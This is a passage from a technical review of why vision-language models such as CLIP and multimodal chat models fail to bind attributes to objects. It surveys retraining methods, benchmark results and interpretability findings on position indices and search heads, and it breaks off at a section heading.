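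Accuracy fell again above about 3.5 attributes per object, probably because a long list of attributes identifies a picture even without the pairings. Similarly, the models recognised colour easily but often bound it poorly. Gurung and colleagues attribute this to colour having seven possible values, while the other attributes have two or three. Knowing that a picture contains something green and a 6 already rules out most of the batch.

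The same trends appeared for combinations of digit and attribute that were missing from training, so the models hadn't just memorised each combination. But coloured digits on a grid are much simpler than photographs, and a digit in the centre only crudely represents the object a photographer would notice. The realistic settings are also based on only 100 labelled pairs. Gurung and colleagues expect the same trends in real data, but say that labelling enough of it to check would be too expensive. They suggest leaving the salient object out of some captions, which can be tried without a perfect dataset.

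### Would more captions of the same kind help?

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) uses pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people say, to explain why people leave details out of captions. Someone captioning a photo of two pets will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" gives more detail than most readers want and suggests that the position matters.

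They searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, for words about position, number, negation and time. They checked samples by hand to see how often the words described something visible in the picture. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions describe spatial relations, 0.1% use negation, 0.2% describe order in time and 1.7% give a count.

CLIP-style models did badly on tests of these four skills. Extrapolating from models of different sizes, Kamath and colleagues estimate that CLIP would need unmanageably more data or parameters to match people. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help, but giving caption writers different instructions did. For the same COCO photographs, the instructions used for two newer datasets produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as COCO's own instructions.

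The study deliberately excludes colour. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, and black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one object and apply it to another. This is a good argument about recognising colours, but it doesn't settle whether a model learns which object is black, since a caption about black shoes may mention no other object.

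So their result on scale doesn't automatically carry over to binding, though there is some reason to expect a similar one. If people's captioning habits stay the same, a collection ten times larger has the same proportion of captions that reward binding. This would fit the SugarCrepe results, where larger models were not consistently better at attribute swaps.

### Is the text encoder the bottleneck?

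Kamath, Hessel and Chang proposed a different explanation in 2023, when they found that a language model often couldn't reconstruct a caption from CLIP's text embedding. If the text encoder discards the pairings of attributes with objects, the text embedding has no pairings for the image encoder to match.

The text-encoder account partly overlaps with the training account. The text encoder learned from the same contrastive loss, so any attribute-object pairings it discards may be ones that the loss did little to reward. The two accounts still differ on what needs fixing. If the text encoder were the bottleneck, no change to the image encoder or to the comparison between image and text embeddings would be enough.

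For short captions about coloured objects, the evidence suggests that the text encoder isn't the bottleneck. LABCLIP's matrix couldn't have raised accuracy on familiar objects if the text embeddings had already lost the pairings. Crowded scenes also reduced probe accuracy more for images than for captions. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that this is because a caption names its objects in separate words, while the image encoder has to pick them out of overlapping pixels. The text encoder could still be a bottleneck for longer or more complicated descriptions.

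### Errors that come from having more to check

Another reason longer captions cause trouble is that they contain more things to get wrong. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate this effect from the difficulty of combining them.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote captions from labelled photographs, such as "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling." For each caption they made several wrong versions, each with one item replaced, such as "chair" for "sofa". They also split the caption into short statements, such as "There is a sofa in the image", and made the same replacement in each. A model passes the full test if it scores the true caption above every wrong version, and passes the split test if it scores every true statement above its wrong version. Both tests require the model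 to detect the same errors, so Gandhi and colleagues attribute any drop in performance on the full test to the need to combine the parts.

Across 87,000 picture-caption pairs, they found such a penalty in standard dual encoders, in models trained specifically for composition and in a recent embedding model built on a chat model. But it accounted for only part of the decline on longer captions. In a second analysis of 274,000 pairs, accuracy on each skill fell mainly as captions included more items of the kind being tested. For example, attribute errors were harder to detect in captions with more attributes. Extra items of other kinds mostly helped, perhaps by providing context.

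Gandhi and colleagues call one of these skills attribute binding, but their wrong captions use a replacement that appears nowhere in the photograph's labels, so a bag-of-words model could often reject them. Their results suggest that some errors on long captions have a cause other than a failure to combine the parts. They don't show how much of the failure on swaps has the same cause, but it is probably not most of it, because CLIP does badly on swaps even when a caption has only two objects and two colours.

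## Can retraining make contrastive encoders bind attributes?

Retraining makes dual encoders bind attributes more often, but no method so far makes them reliable. On SugarCrepe, the better retrained models choose the true caption over one with swapped attributes 75 to 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the small CLIP model and 100% for people. Part of the improvement can come from learning to reject captions that look altered, and most retrained models get worse at ordinary image classification.

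### Adding swapped captions to the batch

If contrastive training rarely rewards binding because swaps rarely turn up in a batch, the obvious repair is to put them there. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with NegCLIP, the first widely used repair. They trained the small CLIP model further on COCO:

1. For each caption, language software exchanges two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or longer noun phrases. This gives up to five altered captions, and one of them joins the batch, chosen afresh on each pass through the data.
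2. For each picture, CLIP finds the three most similar pictures in COCO. One of them also joins the batch, with its own caption and an altered version of that caption.
3. The model scores every picture against every caption, true or altered, so $N$ pictures give $N \times 2N$ scores.

The loss for picture $i$ becomes

$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s^-_{ij}/\tau}}$$

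where $s^-_{ij}$ is the score of picture $i$ with the altered version of caption $j$. The other half of the loss, which picks a picture for each caption, leaves out the altered captions because no picture matches them.

A bag-of-words model gives a caption and its swap the same score. When both are candidates for a picture, the true caption gets at most half of the total, so $L_i$ can't fall below $\log 2$, about 0.693. When one wrong caption in a million was a swap, binding attributes lowered the loss by only about 0.022 per picture.

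But a model can also reduce this loss without binding. In one of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' examples, the altered caption has a horse drinking grass and a zebra eating water. A text encoder that gave such implausible captions a low score with every picture would do well in training.

To separate the effect of the altered captions from the effect of COCO itself, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained a control on COCO without the hard negatives:

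| Test | CLIP | COCO only | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO attribute swaps | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| ARO relation swaps | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| True caption among scrambled ones (COCO) | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| ImageNet | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Finding a COCO picture's caption | 50% | 59% | 56% |
| Finding a COCO caption's picture | 30% | 42% | 41% |

Of the three tests with altered captions, attribute swaps improved least, by nine points, and three of those came from COCO alone. The largest gain was on scrambled captions, which look most like the altered captions from training. (Two later studies put CLIP's ImageNet accuracy at about 63%, so in that row only the differences between columns mean much.)

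### Changes that keep the meaning

Every altered caption in NegCLIP's training is wrong, so the model never has to learn that a caption can change and still be true. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained this way also reject altered captions that are still true, which they call hard positives.

Each item has one picture, two true captions and one wrong caption. For 28,748 attribute swaps from ARO, Kamath and colleagues made the second true caption by exchanging the two whole phrases, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" became "the open door and the crouched cat". For another 27,443 items, they replaced a word with a near-synonym. For example, a white toilet became an ivory toilet in the second true caption, while the wrong caption described an orange toilet. A model passes an item only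 if it scores both true captions above the wrong one, which random scores would do a third of the time.

The table includes DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP trained on captions written by a language model and on hard negatives with a replaced word. The last two models are Kamath and colleagues' own:

| Model | Swaps, original caption only | Swaps, both true captions | Replaced attributes, original only | Replaced attributes, both |
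|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| CLIP | 60.5% | 49.6% | 68.1% | 49.0% |
| NegCLIP | 70.9% | 56.7% | 73.4% | 58.2% |
| DAC-LLM | 72.0% | 61.1% | 86.8% | 44.9% |
| Trained on hard negatives | 74.3% | 60.5% | 77.5% | 60.8% |
| Trained on both kinds | 73.2% | 61.1% | 74.5% | 67.7% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A second requirement lowers the score of any imperfect model, including CLIP, so a drop by itself doesn't show that hard negatives did harm. It is more useful to compare how much of its lead over CLIP each model keeps. On replaced attributes, DAC-LLM goes from leading CLIP by almost 19 points to trailing it by 4, because it has learned to give a changed caption a lower score whether or not the change alters its meaning. On the replacement items, its average scores are 0.160 for the original caption, 0.134 for the wrong one and 0.131 for the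 true rewording.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that earlier work significantly overstated its improvements. That conclusion fits DAC-LLM's results on replaced words much better than NegCLIP's on swaps, where NegCLIP's lead over CLIP fell by about a third, from 10.4 points to 7.1. NegCLIP did become somewhat more erratic, ranking one true caption above the wrong one and the other below it on 26.4% of swap items, compared with 21.7% for CLIP.

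The remaining advantage may still not reflect attribute binding. A model that merely gave lower scores to captions with implausible phrases such as "open cat" would meet both requirements, because reordering the phrases doesn't make a caption less plausible.

Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on both hard negatives and reworded true captions. The language model LLaMA 2 rewrote 591,753 COCO captions without changing their meaning, and each was used in training alongside its original and a hard negative. The loss had a term that pushed the wrong caption away and a new term that kept the original and its rewording close. Accuracy with both true captions rose from 60.8% to 67.7% for replaced attributes, but by only 0.6 points for swaps.

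Training on one kind of harmless change didn't carry over to the other. A model trained only on replacements scored 55.6% on swaps with both true captions, worse than one trained on hard negatives alone. So hard positives seem to teach a model to ignore particular changes rather than to recognize in general when two captions mean the same thing.

### Matching pictures with noun phrases

In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) propose C2LIP, a method that doesn't use altered captions. They base it on two diagnoses: long captions contain so many clues that a bag of words is enough to identify the right picture, and pooling everything into one vector mixes up attributes from different objects before the loss can reward keeping them apart.

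For the first problem, they cut captions into noun phrases such as "a red couch". The phrase's vector $c_k$ is a pooled combination of the text encoder's vectors for its tokens. If $u_i$ is the vector for picture $i$ and the batch contains $K$ phrases, the noun-phrase loss is

$$L_{\text{phrase}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(z_{ik}(a\,u_i\cdot c_k + b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $z_{ik}$ is 1 if phrase $k$ comes from picture $i$'s caption and −1 if it doesn't. Each picture-phrase pair is a separate yes-or-no decision. Suppose another picture in the batch shows a blue couch on a red rug. A bag-of-words model would match that picture with "a red couch", since the picture contains both a couch and something red, and the loss would penalise the match.

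The second problem calls for a loss that acts on the patch vectors before the encoder merges them. C2LIP uses the phrase as an attention query over the picture's patches. If $p_{im}$ is the vector for patch $m$, the picture gets a separate vector for each phrase:

$$\hat u_i(c_k) = \sum_m \alpha_m(c_k)\,p_{im}$$

The weight $\alpha_m(c_k)$ is larger for patches that match the phrase. The same yes-or-no loss then compares $\hat u_i(c_k)$ with $c_k$. This step has no learned parameters of its own and runs only in training. After training, the model still compares one vector per picture with one per caption.

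Pham and colleagues applied the method to a base-size SigLIP, using CC3M photographs with new captions that describe objects and attributes more fully. Ordinary training on these captions raised SigLIP's score on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps from 71.5% to 74.2%. Adding the noun-phrase loss raised it to 78.5%, and adding the attention step raised it to 78.8%. More than a third of the gain therefore came from the captions, and almost none came from the attention step, which was meant to fix the pooling problem. However, the attention step's loss had only a hundredth of the weight of the noun-phrase loss, so this is a weak test of the pooling diagnosis.

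A text-only model trained on COCO captions also reached 78.8% on these items, so C2LIP's SugarCrepe score can't establish that it binds attributes. SugarCrepe++, a 2024 extension, provides better evidence. It pairs each picture with two true captions that are worded differently, and a model must score both above a false one. C2LIP gets 66.2% of the attribute-swap items right, ten points more than SigLIP.

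Chat models take in patch vectors, so they offer another check on whether those vectors improved. Pham and colleagues built two chat models that differed only in their image encoder. On SugarCrepe's object and attribute swaps combined, the model with C2LIP scored 78.5% and the one with SigLIP scored 77.0%, so the patch vectors seem to have improved only slightly.

### The cost in general accuracy

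Pham and colleagues ran C2LIP and several earlier methods through the same evaluation. "Two true captions" is SugarCrepe++'s attribute-swap score, where chance is 33.3%, and COCO retrieval is the share of searches with a right answer in the top five:

| Model | What is trained | Attribute swaps | Two true captions | ImageNet | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP | Nothing further | 64.0%* | – | 63.3% | 65.4% |
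| NegCLIP | CLIP, on swapped captions | 75.4% | 55.0% | 55.7% | 73.9% |
| CE-CLIP | CLIP, on swapped and replaced words | 77.0% | 32.3% | 40.4% | 71.9% |
| DAC-LLM | CLIP, on machine-written captions and replaced words | 74.2% | 32.9% | 51.1% | 59.0% |
| CLIC | CLIP, on hard negatives from web captions | 74.0% | 62.2% | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| Kamath and colleagues' model | CLIP, on hard negatives and hard positives | 73.2%† | 61.1%† | 49.9% | – |
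| SigLIP | Nothing further | 71.5% | 56.3% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
| SigLIP, control | SigLIP, on the new CC3M captions | 74.2% | – | 75.9% | 80.3% |
| C2LIP | SigLIP, on noun phrases | 78.8% | 66.2% | 73.5% | 82.7% |

\* From the original SugarCrepe study. † From ARO, so not comparable with the rest of the column.

C2LIP has the highest score, but it also started from the strongest base model. It gained 7 points over that model on attribute swaps, while NegCLIP gained 11 over its own. CLIC's apparent improvement on ImageNet is uncertain because it may have started from a version of CLIP that scores 68.4%.

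The methods rank very differently on SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++. CE-CLIP comes second on SugarCrepe's ordinary swaps, but both it and DAC-LLM fall to chance on SugarCrepe++, where each image has two true captions. DAC-LLM does fairly well on Kamath and colleagues' reordered phrases, presumably because reordering keeps all the same words.

The loss of ImageNet accuracy has at least two sources. Kamath and colleagues' final model lost 13.5 points, but CLIP lost 10 when they trained it on COCO without altered captions, so most of the loss came from training on a narrow set of photographs. C2LIP lost only 2.6 points, and the cause was different, because the control lost just 0.2. Pham and colleagues suggest that C2LIP represents the whole scene, whereas ImageNet rewards a model for attending to the most prominent object and ignoring the rest. If they are right, which they haven't tested directly,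 some loss on ImageNet may be a side effect of binding.

### Changing the comparison instead of the encoder

Scoring parts of the caption separately, without retraining, is not enough to fix attribute binding, and *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why. For a photograph of a blue scooter in front of a green vintage car, CLIP scored "blue vintage car" higher than "green vintage car". Although the phrase names only one object, the single vector for the whole picture still encodes the scooter's blue color.

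ABE-CLIP compares words with patches, as Kang and colleagues' method does, but trains nothing. It has three steps:

1. Compute the cosine between each word's vector and each patch's vector, keep the patches most similar to the word, and average. The mean over all words is the basic score $S$.
2. Correct the word vectors. For "a yellow cylinder and a red cube", the software finds objects similar to a cube and measures how the text encoder's vectors for them change when "red" is added. It adds the average change to the vector for "cube", and subtracts the corresponding change for "yellow". The vector for "red" gets the vector for "cube" added to it. Repeating the first step with the corrected vectors gives $S'$.
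3. Add the size of the change to the corrected score, which gives $S' + |S' - S|$, and combine the result with CLIP's ordinary score.

The last formula gives $S + 2d$ if the correction raises the score by $d$, and $S$ if the correction lowers it. Tying colours more firmly to their objects should raise the score of a true caption more than that of a swapped one.

Zhang and colleagues report that ABE-CLIP outperforms methods that need extensive training. But it depends on word and patch vectors that already match. CLIP's training never required them to match, and Kang and colleagues found that a word often has low similarity to the patches showing its object. FG-CLIP, one of the models Zhang and colleagues discuss, was trained to match phrases with image regions and to reject hard negatives, so a good result with such an encoder wouldn't show that binding needs no training.

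Object-centric CLIP, which Rim Assouel and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes both the architecture and the training. As Pham and colleagues describe it, a language model breaks the caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations. The system then uses attention to build a separate image representation for each part of the caption, during both training and search. Pham and colleagues object that the language model does most of the binding. That seems right for the caption, but the image side still has to determine which object in the picture has which attribute. They also object to the extra computation, because the system must run separately for each part of a caption, while an ordinary dual encoder can compute a picture's vector once and reuse it for every search.

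### Results on unfamiliar data

NegCLIP learned from COCO captions, and its improvement on attribute swaps carries over to the differently worded captions in ARO. ARO's pictures come from Visual Genome, which overlaps heavily with COCO, so this result doesn't show how NegCLIP handles unfamiliar photographs. NegCLIP also improved on SugarCrepe++, which gives each image two true captions. On that benchmark's swaps of objects and attributes together, it scored 53.4%, compared with 45.7% for the CLIP model it started from. In retrieval, the share of searches with a right answer in the top five rose by 8.5 points on COCO but fell by 2 to 3 points on DOCCI and ImageInWords, two sets of detailed image descriptions. C2LIP improved slightly on both of those sets.

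More detailed captions may help as much as a new loss. In Pham and colleagues' evaluation on SugarCrepe's combined swaps, CLIPS, a large model trained on detailed captions, scored 77.8%, compared with 72.8% for a large SigLIP and 73.1% for the much smaller C2LIP. CLIPS also beat both on SugarCrepe++'s swaps. This fits Gurung and colleagues' finding that models learn binding from captions with more attributes, although CLIPS and SigLIP differ in more than their captions.

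Longer descriptions remain difficult after retraining. When Gandhi and colleagues tested NegCLIP and CE-CLIP on captions with increasing numbers of objects, attributes and relations, both declined in the same pattern as ordinary dual encoders.

The photograph benchmarks don't separate familiar combinations, such as a red car, from combinations a model never saw in training. Koishigarina and colleagues separated them in artificial scenes, where even a fully retrained CLIP almost always chose the wrong caption for combinations of colour and object missing from its training.

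## Why do multimodal chat models still confuse the objects in an image?

Multimodal chat models confuse objects mainly when a picture contains many objects that share features. To find or describe one object, the model has to pick out the right image patches, but every object with the same colour or shape also matches part of the description. The best models of 2026 pass simple versions of the tests that exposed the problem in 2024. Researchers have learned about the cause from smaller, open models because they can't inspect the inner workings of commercial ones.

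These errors may arise after the image is encoded, when the language model looks up an object. Patch vectors can retain most of the pairings between objects and attributes even in a crowded scene, so the encoder need not be the cause.

### Tests from 2024

Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, four leading chat models of the time. In one task, a visual search, the models had to say whether a picture contained a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so only the combination of colour and shape identified the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of distractors increased, up to 50. In an easier version, the target was the only green object among red circles, and all four models had perfect accuracy however many circles there were.

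The number of objects therefore can't explain the errors by itself. Colour alone gives the answer in the easier version, so it doesn't test whether the models can make out small letters, but they showed the same pattern with computer-drawn spheres and cubes. The models were also told to describe each shape before answering, so listing the objects in words wasn't enough to prevent errors.

The models also had to count up to 20 objects. They were accurate up to about five and much worse from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. But swapping attributes between identical objects changes nothing, so swaps can't explain the counting errors in that case. A model could instead lose track of which objects it has counted.

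A third task, describing a whole scene, is closer to attribute binding. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of interference by counting "feature triplets", or sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The scenes had 8 to 15 objects, and the models made more errors on scenes with more triplets. Text-to-image models showed a similar pattern when drawing such scenes.

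The triplet count is only a rough measure of how often a model could misbind features. A red cube and a blue sphere share no features and form no triplet, but a model can still swap their colours. Campbell and colleagues also scored descriptions by their edit distance from the correct one, which counts missing objects as well as wrong pairings. Scenes full of similar objects could increase both kinds of error.

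In the last task, a model saw a pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". Campbell and colleagues showed the three pairs either in one image or in three separate images. They also asked the models to list the features of every object:

| Model | Analogy, one image | Analogy, separate images | Features, one image | Features, separate images |
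|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91% | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4v's results fit the binding explanation, because separating the pairs improved both its feature lists and its analogies. Gemini's results don't fit it, because Gemini listed every feature correctly and still got only slightly more than half the analogies right, which means its difficulty was with the reasoning.

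According to Campbell and colleagues, the errors suggest that the models reuse the same code for "red" across different objects. If a model had an unrelated code for every combination, such as one for "red cube" and another for "red sphere", similar objects wouldn't interfere with each other. Reusing codes helps a model recognise combinations it hasn't seen before, but makes objects easier to confuse. Campbell and colleagues therefore warn that training a model directly on tasks where these errors occur might remove the errors but make the model worse at generalising.

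### Search and counting in 2026

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, ran similar search tests on newer models. The target was a red T among red Ls and black Ts, in displays of 4 to 32 letters. These are the results for the largest displays:

| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
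| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Half the displays contained the target, so GPT-4o did no better than guessing. It must have missed nearly every target, because the models almost never reported one that wasn't there. Wick used 50 displays of this size, so a score of 98% means one error.

Wick also counted the tokens each model generated while reasoning, as a rough equivalent of human reaction time. When a target was present, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each extra letter. When the target was the only red letter, the number of tokens barely changed as letters were added. Treisman and Gelade found a similar pattern in human search times. However, people take longer per item to confirm that a target is absent, whereas in this task GPT-5.5 used more tokens per item when the target was present. In a search for a black T among black Ls, its token count rose more steeply when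 there was no target, which is closer to the human pattern.

Long written reasoning isn't always necessary. Claude Opus 4.8 used a median of about five tokens per display in the colour-and-shape search, and three or four in the search for a black T, where it made no errors. The token count doesn't show how the model found the target, because it could do the work within the network before producing any text.

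Wick tested whether GPT-5.5 was using tokens to make out small letters rather than to search. Blurring the displays didn't reduce its accuracy, and only the most extreme blur increased its token use. The model used at least as many tokens on the original letters as on mildly blurred ones, so legibility probably wasn't the main reason it used so many.

Both frontier models also counted one to four Ts among as many as 32 letters, Claude Opus 4.8 with 96.7% accuracy and GPT-5.5 with 99.3%. This test did not repeat the 2024 counting test, in which accuracy fell only when there were six or more objects to count.

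In the one remaining failure, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly reported a tilted bar on 49 of 100 trials in which every bar was vertical. GPT-5.5 made no errors on these displays but used far more tokens than in the reverse task. Claude's errors here aren't binding errors, because a tilted bar differs from a vertical one in a single feature.

Searching for a coloured letter among 32 is therefore largely solved for these two models. Wick used only letters and bars, with 25 displays for each combination of conditions, and didn't ask the models to describe whole scenes in which many objects share features. The tests don't establish how often the best models still confuse objects in crowded photographs.

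### How a chat model finds the right object

In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) worked out how seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters keep track of objects. Suppose a picture shows a red cube on the left and a blue sphere on the right, and the model has to continue the sentence "This image contains a red cube and a". It needs to find the object the sentence hasn't mentioned.

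Assouel and colleagues found that the models do this with position indices. An index is a pattern of activity that stands for an object's place in the scene, whatever the object looks like. Three groups of attention heads handle the indices. (An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel.) In Qwen2-VL, they work in this order:

1. **Retrieving the index.** While the model processes the words "red cube", heads in layers 12 to 16 match them with the image patches that show the red cube and bring back its index, "left".
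2. **Selecting the next index.** At the last word of the prompt, heads in layers 18 and 19 use the indices already mentioned to select the remaining one, "right".
3. **Retrieving the features.** Heads in layers 20 to 27 use "right" to find the matching patches and bring back "blue" and "sphere".

The model's internal activity changes accordingly. At the last word, layer 19 separates scenes by the missing object's position but not by its colour and shape. By layer 27, this has reversed.

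To test whether particular heads carry an index, Assouel and colleagues ran the model again with the same sentence and the same two objects, but with the cube on the right. They then copied the heads' output at the words "red cube" from this run into the original one. If those heads carry the cube's position, the model should now treat "right" as already mentioned, select "left" and answer "red" again. If they carry only the cube's colour and shape, nothing should change, because both pictures contain the same red cube.

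They measured the effect with the score

$$s = \big(M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]\big) - \big(M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a]\big)$$

Here $M(c)[a]$ is the model's raw score for answer $a$ in the original run $c$, and $c^*$ is the same run with the copied activity. The normal answer $a$ is "blue" and the predicted answer $a^*$ is "red". A positive $s$ means that copying the activity moved the model towards "red". To identify the heads that select an index, Assouel and colleagues copied activity at the last word instead. For the heads that retrieve features, they changed only the missing object's features, so copying should change the answer to the new colour.

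They also edited the indices directly. If $d_i$ is a head's average output for index $i$, they changed its output $o$ to

$$\tilde{o} = o + \alpha\,(d_{\text{left}} - d_{\text{right}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This should make the model describe the object on the left instead of the one on the right. In realistic renderings of two coloured animals, edits of this kind worked more than 79% of the time for every model and all three groups of heads. (For the heads that retrieve features, the edit was to their queries rather than their output.) These are results for the best settings of $\alpha$ and the number of heads, so they may be somewhat flattering, but they would be hard to explain if the model didn't use the indices.

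The image patches carry the indices too. The paper's first version, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), describes a test in which Qwen2-VL had to name the colour of a given shape in a picture of four objects. Swapping the indices of two objects' patches in layers 21 to 28 made the model give the other object's colour 93 to 99% of the time. Swapping them only in earlier layers was far less effective. The patches still showed the same colours and shapes, so the swap in effect caused a binding error on purpose.

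In the Qwen models, the indices mostly represent an object's position relative to the other objects, not a fixed place in the image, though this was less clear in the LLaVA models. The models also use the same indices for different tasks. When Assouel and colleagues took the correct index from the description task and added it during questions such as "what colour is the object directly above the circle?", accuracy rose in all five models that weren't already near perfect. This intervention isn't a practical remedy, because the experimenters had to know where the answer was.

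### When the index fails

The indices are weaker in scenes where objects share features. Assouel and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL scenes with nine objects and asked it to name the object missing from a description. Its accuracy was 99% when every object had its own colour and shape, but 89% when the objects were all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. With 16 objects, accuracy fell from 79% in scenes with less overlap to 59% in scenes with more.

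They then tried to repair the index by replacing the model's layer 18 activity at the last word of the prompt. The replacement was the average activity from scenes with less overlap whose missing object was in the same position. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94% with nine objects and from 59% to 70% with 16. This recovered about half of the accuracy lost to overlap, so a weak index is at least part of the cause, and later layers can often retrieve the right features if they receive a good one. But because the repair supplies the correct position, it doesn't explain why the model had trouble finding it.

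In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) propose that the confusion comes from how models represent objects. They showed Qwen2.5-VL single letters in 16 combinations of four colours and four shapes, and averaged the vectors of the patches containing each combination. They then compared the similarities between these 16 vectors with two ideal patterns. In a compositional code, a red T is somewhat similar to a red L and to a green T because it shares one feature with each. In a conjunctive code, each combination is similar only to itself. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

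The 0.63 might suggest that the model also has a partly conjunctive code, but the two ideal patterns are themselves correlated. Suppose the compositional pattern assigns a similarity of 1 to identical combinations, 0.5 to those that share one feature and 0 to the rest. The conjunctive pattern assigns 1 to identical combinations and 0 to everything else. For each letter there is one identical combination, six that share one feature and nine that share none, and the correlation between the patterns comes to

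$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{16} - \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{3}{32}\cdot\tfrac{15}{256}}} \approx 0.63$$

Even a perfectly compositional code would have a correlation of about 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that two other models, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, were also closer to the compositional pattern, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.62.

They then measured Qwen2.5-VL's attention as it searched for a target in a set of 50 objects. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape, and a third shared neither. Attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

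An example with invented scores shows how this could weaken an index. Suppose an object scores one point for each feature it shares with "red cube", and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. In a picture with only a red cube and a blue sphere, the red cube gets 88% of the weight. Adding a red sphere and a blue cube cuts its share to 53% and gives each new object 20%. The head then retrieves a mixture of several positions instead of a clear index for the red cube.

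This account connects the two sets of findings, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Attention to similar objects can also be useful, as when someone looking for a red T concentrates on the red letters. Haputhanthri and colleagues averaged attention over many images, so their results don't show whether the model made more mistakes on images where similar distractors received more attention.

### Training models to point

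People habitually attend to objects one at a time, and a chat model can imitate this by writing down each object's coordinates before it answers. Molmo, a family of open models, learned to do this for counting questions. Its training rewarded correct coordinates but didn't directly control which parts of the image the model attended to.

Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo's attention moves from object to object. For each set of coordinates the model wrote, they calculated the centre of its attention on the image. This centre matched the coordinates most closely in layer 19. When they replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates, and this effect also peaked in layer 19. They traced the effect to a small group of attention heads, which they call search heads.

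The search follows an order. When the experimenters moved attention ahead to a later object, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they moved it back to an earlier object, the model still continued from where it had been, so it must keep some record of how far it has got. This fits Assouel and colleagues' finding that Qwen2-VL always described four objects in a square grid in reading order.

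Qwen2.5-VL has similar search heads. Switching off even a few of them reduced its accuracy sharply, while switching off randomly chosen heads had little effect.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search scenes with 50 objects each. One version learned to answer true or false directly, while the other learned to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour, one object at a time, before answering. The training scenes contained at most one target, such as a blue H. In the test scenes, the target was a combination of colour and letter that had never been a target in training, and there were up to 50 copies of it.

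Both versions were almost perfect with a single target, but only the pointing version worked with several. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct version must have learned a shortcut. For example, it may have detected any object that appeared only once, which would be enough in the training scenes.

The counting results were similar. After training on scenes with up to ten objects, the pointing version could count 11 to 15 objects, including in scenes with more or less variety than it had seen. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on these larger counts. The comparison favours the pointing version, because the direct version had never given an answer above ten in training, while the pointing version could continue its list. Pointing also generalised better on photographs, but both versions struggled there even with counts they had seen in training.

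The pointing version also received much more information in training, since it learned the colour and shape of every object it listed. To find out what helped, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained other versions for the counting task. One listed every object's colour and shape but wrote dots instead of coordinates. Another wrote only dots before answering, which gave it extra steps but no descriptions. A third described each object before giving its coordinates. None did as well as the version that wrote the coordinates first. Writing a location seems to help the model read the right object's features next, which could explain why asking the 2024 models to describe each object wasn't enough.

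Asking for coordinates isn't enough without training, either. The original Qwen2.5-VL did very badly when given the same instructions. After training, it attended less to distractors and more to the target.

The results are consistent with Campbell and colleagues' prediction that direct training would generalise poorly, but they don't show that the direct version switched to a conjunctive code, because a shortcut could produce the same failures. Haputhanthri and colleagues say that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their evidence comes from artificial scenes like those used in training. They acknowledge that producing step-by-step pointing examples for a wide range of tasks would be hard.

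### Training on hard negatives

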